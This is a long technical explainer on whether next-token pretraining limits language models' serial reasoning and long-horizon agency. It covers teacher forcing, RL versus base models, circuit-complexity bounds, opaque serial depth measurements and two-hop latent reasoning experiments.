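# What next-token pretraining may leave out of language models: serial reasoning and long-horizon agency

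## What is pretraining said to leave out?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it to make these predictions on a very large body of existing writing, a stage that *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls pre-training. Critics hold that this stage leaves two abilities undeveloped. These are serial reasoning, which means working through many steps that each depend on the result of the one before, and long-horizon agency, which means pursuing a goal through a task of many dependent actions. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) treat weak long-horizon reasoning and planning as an established limit of next-token prediction, and write that researchers mostly blame the way training feeds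 the model correct text.

### How a model learns and writes

Software splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark, so "The cat sat on the mat." might become seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two steps. The first, attention, updates each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it, so the numbers for "sat" can reflect that a cat did the sitting. A small network then transforms each token's numbers separately, and the next layer starts from the result.

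A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every token the model could write next. Course slides from Waterloo NLP illustrate this with "The cat sat on the", where "mat" has a probability of 0.5, "bench" 0.3 and "dog" 0.01.

Next-token pretraining compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is about 0.69 if "mat" had a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 if it had 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the average penalty.

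In pretraining, a language model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, never from its own output. This is called teacher forcing. If a sentence begins "The cat" and the model favours "dog" after "The", training penalises the error but still uses "The cat" as the context for the next prediction. Because the whole sentence is available from the start, the hardware can process all its positions in parallel, which makes training on huge collections of text practical.

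In autoregressive generation, the model continues from its own output instead of true text. It draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs another forward pass to produce the next one. If it draws "dog" after "The", it has to continue from "The dog". In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing training from generation in this debate. A model may have learned to predict well and still go wrong on its own output, or it may never have learned to predict well.

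Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue documents. Asked where the cat sat, it may reply "on the mat", or it may add three more comprehension questions, since both kinds of document exist. All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning on examples still uses teacher forcing, but replaces the general text with the kind of answers developers want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of training on fixed text, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a variant in which an automatic checker awards 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The steps in between, which the model writes out as its chain of thought (CoT), receive no reward by themselves.

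An agent uses the same kind of network as any other language model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of observing, acting, receiving feedback and acting again. The model writes an action, such as a search query or a command. A program carries it out and adds the result to the input, and the model then writes its next action.

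### A loan and a week of bookkeeping

The alleged gap is in no-CoT reasoning, which means answering without writing intermediate steps. Suppose someone owes 1,000 at 2 per cent interest a month and pays back 100 at the end of each month, and the bank rounds every balance to the cent. The debt is 920.00 after one month, 838.40 after two and 755.17 after three. Each balance depends on the one before it, and the rounding rules out the formula that would otherwise give a later balance directly. A model that writes down each balance can use it as input for the next forward pass. If the model must give only the ninth balance, it has to do the whole chain of calculations within its layers.

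The other gap is in long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps. For example, a bookkeeper takes most of a week to move a shop's books to new accounting software. On Monday she decides which old categories go into which new ones. On Thursday the totals disagree by a few hundred because of one of Monday's decisions. She has to notice the error, trace its cause, and redo whatever depended on it, all while remembering that the goal is a correct tax return. Each step is easy for somebody who has read the manual, but critics doubt that a text predictor can keep the steps consistent with each other and with the goal, even with no limit on the notes it can write.

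### Four readings of "gap"

"Pretraining cannot produce this" may mean several things, and evidence for one of them often leaves the others untouched.

On the architectural reading, the network cannot carry out the computation, however well it is trained. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that a transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence before it emits a token. They make this limit exact using a measure called circuit depth. The loan calculation exceeds the limit once it covers so many months that it needs more sequential work than the layers provide. The bookkeeping task does not obviously exceed it, because the agent writes something at every turn and so gets new forward passes throughout the week.

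The objective reading grants that the network could do the job and blames the training target. Here the defenders of next-token prediction have a strong argument from probability theory. The chain rule breaks the probability of any text into a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

For any body of text, including the complete working records of expert bookkeepers, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but argue that it leaves open what models learn from teacher forcing, and they built a small path-finding puzzle that teacher-forced models fail to learn. To show that the objective causes a failure, an experimenter has to keep the network and data fixed and change only the training target. Mahajan and colleagues came close to this when they pretrained models on identical data with one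 added target, a summary of upcoming text, and improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks by up to 5 per cent.

The gap may also come from the training text. People publish finished accounts but seldom record how they tracked down the errors in them, so even a perfect learner would have few examples of that work to learn from. If the data are at fault, the ability should appear once developers add such records, without any change to the objective.

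The fourth possibility is that the base model already has the ability but rarely uses it, and post-training only makes it use the ability more often. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem in one of every fifty attempts on average will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 128.

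Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models beat their base models on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters led by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain much of this. The team read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale. Within 64 attempts, a base model solved all 29 problems that it had seemed to master only through RL.

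Far fewer than 64 tries can be enough. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made every answer from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, begin with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". With no change to the weights, accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 42 to 78 per cent, against 75 for the RL-trained version. Length alone does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced answers about twice as long but scored worse than no fixed opening. This opening worked because, late in pretraining, the model had been trained on synthetic reasoning traces, 83 per cent of which open with "Okay". When the team replaced that word with "chicken" throughout the training mixture and retrained, answers that began with "Chicken" went from 2.4 to 37.2 per cent correct. Next-token training could evidently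 teach written reasoning from text that contained it. This is more of a problem for the objective reading than for the data reading.

An opening word recovers less of the gain from RL on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 problems from AIME, a demanding American school competition. RL raised a small base model's score on these problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Forcing the base model's answer to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of that gain. Using the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent, with the base model writing everything else. The base model could evidently execute most of a solution, but it did not make a few of the decisions the solution depended on. Whether to call those decisions a new ability is still in dispute.

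All of these experiments let the model write out its reasoning, so they don't measure how many months of the loan it can work through without writing.

For agents, the fourth reading has less support. Zhai and colleagues gave models questions that need two searches in a row, with the second query depending on the first result. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the RL-trained agent solved five that the starting model never solved, and never solved one that the starting model did. The effect is small, and the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison is better evidence about RL than about pretraining. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also compared agents before and after RL, on four interactive benchmarks, and found that the trained agent stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.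 Its individual actions were no better on the whole. On a coding task, it chose the better action in only 46.8 per cent of matched situations. After a planted mistake, however, it chose the better action 67.3 per cent of the time and went on to finish the task in 38.5 per cent of cases, against 22.9 per cent for the starting model. An agent that keeps a shop's books for a week needs to recover from errors in this way. Pass@k is a poor test of agency on tasks that long, because an ability that appears in one of a hundred week-long attempts is of little use to the shop.

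### Three things that can grow

Whether a gap "goes away with scale" depends on what is scaled. Developers can use more computation for pretraining, with larger networks and more text, or for RL. They can also let a finished model write more tokens before it answers or between its actions. A different observation would show that a gap persists under each kind of scaling.

| What grows | The serial gap persists if | The agency gap persists if |
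|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | larger base models manage no more dependent steps without writing them | larger base models, given the same post-training, complete no longer tasks |
| RL compute | more RL leaves the number of unwritten steps where it was | success on long tasks levels off at a low ceiling, whatever the training recipe |
| Tokens at answer time | only written steps help, and silent answers still fail | more reasoning and more turns bring no longer tasks to completion |

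More pretraining compute does little to increase the number of layers in a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the sequential work available between written tokens closely tracks layer count in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including its current flagship GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of 2023's GPT-4. If architecture is what limits silent reasoning, it should improve slowly however much text the models read. Agency has no apparent limit of this kind, and the concern there is a shortage of text. Mahajan and colleagues write that returns from adding data and compute are beginning to diminish as usable text runs short, though they take this as a premise and did not measure it.

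Gains from RL compute also level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2025 study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, fitted S-shaped curves to performance, in which gains start slowly, speed up and then flatten out. The level at which performance flattened varied with the training recipe and was higher for larger models. A plateau under one recipe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting gap. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent.

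At answer time, giving an agent more steps per attempt can solve problems that giving it more attempts cannot. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to find out who the director is before it can look up their nationality, so it needs two searches in the same attempt, and starting over after one search doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage of RL-trained agents widened with more turns, and that under tight limits it shrank or, on some tasks, reversed. A test that cuts agents off early can therefore miss improvement that would be evidence against an agency gap.

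## How much serial computation fits between two written tokens?

A large model performs billions of multiplications in one forward pass, most of them at the same time. The architectural argument for a serial gap concerns only how many can happen one after another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so several people could share the work and finish sooner. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on one another, so extra people would mostly have to wait, even though the puzzle may take no more total work than a page of easy ones.

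A calculation may need fewer serial steps than people usually take to do it. A cashier adds eight prices by keeping a running total, which takes seven additions in a row. Four people could instead add the prices in pairs, two could add the four results, and one could add the last two. That is still seven additions, but it takes only three rounds. Adding n numbers needs about log₂ n rounds, so a thousand numbers take about ten and a million take about twenty.

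### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theorists use circuits to make the amount of serial computation exact. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops, where each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate has its own processor, the depth is the time the calculation takes, however large the circuit is.

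A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The problem is in the class TC⁰ if it can be solved by a family of circuits made of threshold gates, whose depth stays the same as n grows and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least (or at most) k of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, a gate that tests for at most three 1s outputs 0 on 110011, which has four. Without the size limit, a circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

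Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers stay inside TC⁰ under the modest assumption that each number in the network has at most about log n bits, where n is the length of the text. That is enough to point to any position in the text but too little to encode the whole text in one number. The network has a fixed number of layers, and threshold gates can do each layer's work in a constant number of rounds, so a longer text makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper.

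The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but most of its consequences for particular tasks do. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that no transformer of this kind can solve systems of linear equations exactly at every size, but this follows only if TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. Theorists widely expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal's claim about satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, needs only the weaker assumption that TC⁰ differs from the larger class NP. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of school topics carries up through deep trees of prerequisites. It runs into the same obstacle and leaves part of the question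 open for general TC⁰ circuits, and so for transformers.

Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that training at scale requires accepting this limit, because any architecture parallel enough for fast teacher forcing may have a similar one. They add that the limit might help learning by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions, though they have no evidence for this.

### Swapping cups and evaluating circuits

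Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone calls out 1,024 swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. The obvious way to find the final order is to update the row 1,024 times, with each update depending on the result of the one before. But two successive swaps combine into a single rearrangement, which a person can work out without knowing where any cup is.

Suppose we have a row of five cups and swap those in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. The first two swaps move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 2 to 1, and the cup in 3 to 2. The last two move the cup in 3 to 5, the cup in 4 to 3, and the cup in 5 to 4. Two people can work out these two rearrangements at the same time. Combining them moves the first cup to the end of the row and every other cup one place to the left, the same result as doing the four swaps in order. With 1,024 swaps,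 combining pairs this way leaves 512 rearrangements after the first round, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can use this method for any finite automaton, a system that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Many automata need fewer layers still. One layer is enough to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, because attention can count them at once and the small network after it can convert the count to odd or even. Tracking four cups also has a constant-depth solution, because their rearrangements break down into simple counters of this kind. Rearrangements of five cups do not, and a constant-depth solution for them would mean that TC⁰ equals NC¹,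 the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a construction for problems of this type with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 swaps, that is 45 layers. The largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family has 62, enough for 16,384 swaps by the same formula. The TC⁰ result holds for sufficiently long inputs, which here may be longer than anything a user would type.

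Now suppose the input describes a circuit gate by gate and gives the bits that go into it, and the task is to find the output. Working through the gates in order is easy, but combining them in pairs no longer helps. Merging two stretches of the circuit in advance would require working out what they do for every combination of bits that might arrive on the wires. A hundred wires can carry 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, whereas five cups can stand in only 120 orders.

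This rules out one shortcut. Another could exist, but that is doubtful because circuit evaluation is P-complete, which means that any problem in P can be efficiently translated into a circuit to evaluate. A shallow method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a shallow method for everything in P. That would mean NC = P, where NC contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in a depth bounded by a power of log n. Most theorists think NC and P are different. If they are right, Merrill and Sabharwal note in their 2025 paper, even a transformer whose depth grows slowly with its input cannot evaluate every circuit.

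The loan with monthly rounding is an intermediate case between the cups and the circuit. Counted in cents, a debt of up to 1,000 has about 100,000 possible values, so in principle a network could tabulate how each balance changes over two months, then four, then eight. But in the general construction of Liu, Ash and colleagues, the width of the small network in each layer grows with the square of the number of states. The loan would need roughly ten billion units per layer, which is too wide to be practical; the largest Gemma 3 model has 21,504. A cleverer construction might need far fewer.

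| Task | Layers known to be enough | Constant depth fails on large inputs if |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones among n bits | 1 | constant depth is enough |
| Order of five cups after n swaps | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Whether a path links two of n points | 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 | TC⁰ ≠ NL, a class defined by very small memory |
| Output of an arbitrary circuit | no shallow method known | TC⁰ ≠ P |

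The path problem matters for reasoning because following a chain of implications from a premise to a conclusion amounts to finding a path. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer first records which points lie within one link of each other, then within two, then within four, and so on. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points. But the construction also needs n³ filler tokens as working space for n points. For 128 points that is about 2.1 million tokens, far more than the 128,000 that the larger Gemma 3 models accept, so context length can be a limit as well as depth.

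### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues propose that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They count a problem as parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it in a depth bounded by a power of log n, and as inherently serial otherwise. By this standard the five cups are a parallel problem, even though a fixed number of layers probably cannot handle every length of it. The hypothesis is therefore about problems harder than those that merely fall outside TC⁰.

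Their simplest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules describe the whole system. Yet mathematicians have proved that patterns in Rule 110 can carry out any computation. A general shortcut for predicting the row many steps later would therefore be a shortcut for any computation. A similar example from physics is idealised billiard balls, which can imitate logic gates by bouncing off walls and one another.

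The difficulty of predicting the next frame of a video can depend on what a system has kept track of. If a model holds the position and speed of every ball, the next frame takes one simple update. If it has lost track of a ball that rolled out of view, it has to replay every collision since it last saw the ball. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why video generators produce physically impossible scenes.

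They also constructed decision problems in which any policy that is even approximately optimal requires inherently serial computation. They include mathematical questions too, and point out that a grade-school word problem is a graph of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, so it resembles circuit evaluation with arithmetic in place of logic.

Some of these examples are better supported than others. The results on Rule 110 and billiard balls rest on proofs that these systems can carry out any computation, and on the assumption that P contains problems no shallow circuit can solve. The theorem on decisions shows that serial decision problems exist, but not how common they are. The case for mathematics is an analogy, and a weak one for school exercises. Evaluating circuits is hard for shallow networks because circuits can grow without limit, whereas a school exercise has only a few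 steps, which may well fit into one forward pass. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues limit their claims to the worst case, and accept that a parallel method might solve most instances that come up in practice, or come close enough to be useful.

They also cite experiments by other researchers. In one, a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers of 4,096. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although extra depth can also help a network for reasons unrelated to inherently serial problems.

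### Counting the steps in real models

Ten layers and ten million layers both count as constant depth in TC⁰, so the class can't be used to tell real models apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a numerical measure called opaque serial depth. They treat the model as a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. Whoever applies the measure then marks the points in the circuit where a human could read the values. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function. In an ordinary language model every written token is readable, so the measure covers one forward pass and restarts with each new token.

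Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is usually hopeless, but any equivalent circuit gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero. This takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps), and sets negatives to zero (1 step), which makes 4.
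- The output unit multiplies four numbers and adds the products, which takes 3.

The total is 9. The same counting works for a transformer with L layers, T tokens of text and D numbers per token. Each layer sums lists of about D numbers, and attention also sums over up to T tokens. Adding in pairs takes about log D rounds for the first kind of sum and log T for the second, so the depth of the whole forward pass is O(L(log T + log D)), meaning at most a constant times that expression. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds very little. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, so doubling the text adds eight steps.

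| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth, at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth.

The figure of 11,662 counts individual operations on numbers, so it is not a count of the thoughts a model can have in a row. A typical layer of the 1B model takes 169 steps, 68 of which rescale numbers before and after the main operations. The figure also depends on what counts as one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted 4,490 steps for the 1B model by hand, but their automated count gives 5,728. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so they can merge many operations, and they bound the same model at 1,954 steps. They recommend stating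 a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, counting both the same way.

If a task needs more than 11,662 sequential steps, Gemma 3 27B cannot complete it between two tokens. To show that a particular task exceeds this limit, one has to know that no method solves it in fewer sequential steps, and nobody can yet prove that even for circuit evaluation. The practical case for a limit therefore combines a measured upper bound on the model's serial computation with a well-supported guess about how many sequential steps the task needs.

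Sheffield and colleagues estimate that this ceiling rises in open-weight models with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model needs sixteen times as many active parameters to double its depth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have, depth would grow by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years. By their count, no open-weight model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

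Some models have a high count of serial steps for uninteresting reasons. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from a routine with no learned weights that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure, since such a routine could hardly do any reasoning.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, may be shallower than ordinary models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues automatically calculated a depth of 4,096 for one with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The use of experts explains only part of this difference, because the mixture-of-experts model also had 28 layers instead of 48, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

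Sheffield and colleagues count a written token as readable if the model first acquired its meaning in pretraining, even if later training has turned the text into gibberish. A low depth score therefore does not guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. They chose this rule so that a developer could work out a model's depth before training it. Designs that pass hidden states from one step to the next without writing tokens can have far greater depth.

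### What training finds

A proof that some weights solve a problem does not show that training will find them. Liu, Ash and colleagues tested whether it does by training small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including rearrangements of five objects. Each input was a random sequence of 100 moves, and the network had to output the state after every move. Training used at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 per cent of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. The other runs were often much worse, and accuracy sometimes fell as training went on.

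These solutions were also fragile. Accuracy dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. On the odd-or-even task, it also fell when the proportion of ones differed from the one-half used in training, probably because the network counts the ones and then looks up whether that count is odd or even, which fails for counts that were rare in training. Recurrent networks, which update a single state after each input, did not have these problems, and neither did transformers trained to write out each state in turn.

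Merrill and Sabharwal tested how depth and width affect what a transformer learns. They trained networks on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves, where each move rearranged five objects in a way that an even number of swaps can produce. For each network, they recorded the furthest position at which it was at least 95 per cent accurate. Between 6 and 24 layers, doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. Their fitted line implies that a 6-layer network can follow about 23 moves and a 24-layer network about 310. Width helped much less. By their fit for 6-layer networks, making the network eight times as wide added only about 22 moves.

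So depth seems to limit what transformers learn on this task, roughly as the theory predicts. But both studies gave the network the correct state after every move, which ordinary text rarely does. For example, a newspaper report of a football match mentions the goals and the final score, but readers have to work out the score after each goal themselves.

Liu, Ash and colleagues also hid some of the states during training. When they revealed only a small share, transformers could fail to learn the rearrangements of five objects, while a recurrent network stayed accurate throughout. Hiding the states makes the solution harder to find in training but doesn't change what a transformer can compute. A model pretrained on text that mostly skips the intermediate states may therefore use much less serial depth than its layers provide.

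## How many reasoning steps can models do without writing them down?

In the experiments with swapped objects, the input contained everything the network needed. Most questions people ask also draw on facts that a model learned in training, and language models have long had trouble chaining even two of these. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then recall whom he married. Researchers call each step a hop and call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity. A model that must answer immediately has to do both hops in a single forward pass.

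Two look-ups should need only a small part of the thousands of serial steps in a forward pass, but the model also has to reach the stored facts in the right order. A transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, and it seems to keep each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If Lennon's marriage is stored around layer 10 and the performer of Imagine around layer 20, the model has already passed the layers that store the marriage by the time it finds Lennon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, half of all pairs would be in the right order. A model limited only by layer order should therefore be right about half the time, or more often if it stores some facts in several places.

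### Early tests with two facts

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues measured what they called the compositionality gap by asking the GPT-3 family of models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic subjects. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this gap as the share of questions where a model gets each hop right separately but the combined question wrong. If a model knows both facts for 80 questions out of 100 and answers 50 of those 80 correctly, the gap is 30 per cent. Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink with model size, because larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations. The 2025 paper found a gap in newer models too, on a wider range of tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies.

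Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, examined the two hops separately inside LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, from song to singer, they replaced the song with another and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name stood out more in the hidden layers when the prompt mentioned his song. In the best layer, it did for 71 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

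To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues adjusted the hidden state to strengthen the trace of Wonder's name. If the model was using that trace, its answer should have moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Wonder directly. This happened for 64 per cent of prompts in the smallest model and 61 per cent in the largest. Larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it. The results varied a great deal by subject. For questions about the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the second hop appeared in more than 80 per cent of prompts at every model size. They looked for only one route through the network, so they may have underestimated how often the models combined facts.

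The second hop may fail because the first finishes too late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then copied the hidden state at the word "Imagine" into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. If the model described John Lennon, the bridge entity in this example, it had completed the first hop. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model went on to answer correctly, and around layer 12 when it failed. The method detected the bridge entity in only 46 per cent of cases, so these averages leave out many questions.

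Biran and colleagues also reran questions where the model knew both facts but had failed to combine them. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one, and let the forward pass continue from there. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. However, they counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. The experiment shows that the model could often have reached the second fact, but it doesn't provide a way to choose the right layers without already knowing the answer.

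### Facts the model learned separately

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking two hops. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many articles, so a model could connect them without first retrieving Lennon. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues cite this work as evidence that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' apparent success on real-world questions. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues, who found two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

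Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts and then had to answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. They recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

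The order in which the layers stored the facts wasn't the cause. Balesni and colleagues retrained Llama so that only its early layers learned the first fact of each pair and only later layers learned the second, and it still failed to combine them. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer didn't help either. The models could combine invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. In these cases, the model may have linked Russ to Showing directly, or it may not have needed to retrieve the facts from its weights.

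One version of the experiment gives clear evidence of reasoning across separate facts. The team taught Llama facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language or birth country, then asked questions about those things, such as who created that person's favourite language. Because the people were invented, no text written before the experiment could connect them with the answers. The model recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the facts about real things about 65 per cent of the time. It answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly, a little under a third of what its knowledge would allow.

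So a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters could do two hops in one forward pass, but not reliably. Balesni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer, in a form that the next look-up can't use as a starting point. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) extends this idea, attributing the failure to the way fine-tuning stores the fact. When the researchers stored a new fact in the form the model uses when it reads about an entity, the model combined that fact with others more often than it combined facts it already knew. If this is right, the failure on invented facts is due more to fine-tuning than to limits on what a transformer can compute.

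### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can handle much longer chains. An independent tester wrote 24 multi-hop questions and asked Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times, collecting 540 answers from each model. The prompts told the models to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens for any answer, although outsiders can't independently check this.

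One question was to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Answering it requires identifying the grain, taking its first three letters, matching them to a first name and recalling a physicist. Astra answered correctly every time, while Sol never did. When the tester replaced "sake" with the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white, Astra was still correct every time and Sol was correct 5 per cent of the time.

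A harder question started from a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The tester then made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
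| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The shortest version takes three steps: find the inventor, count the letters, and find the element. Each row below it adds one more step. Overall, the tester estimated that Astra manages about four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. These figures are rough, because repeating a question 20 times shows how reliably a model answers that question but gives little evidence about other questions with the same number of hops. The tester also suspected that the hop counts in the published charts were off by one.

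Both models scored zero on a cipher task in which they saw one coded phrase with its solution and had to decode a new message without writing out any steps. Knowing more facts wouldn't have helped.

### A time horizon without written reasoning

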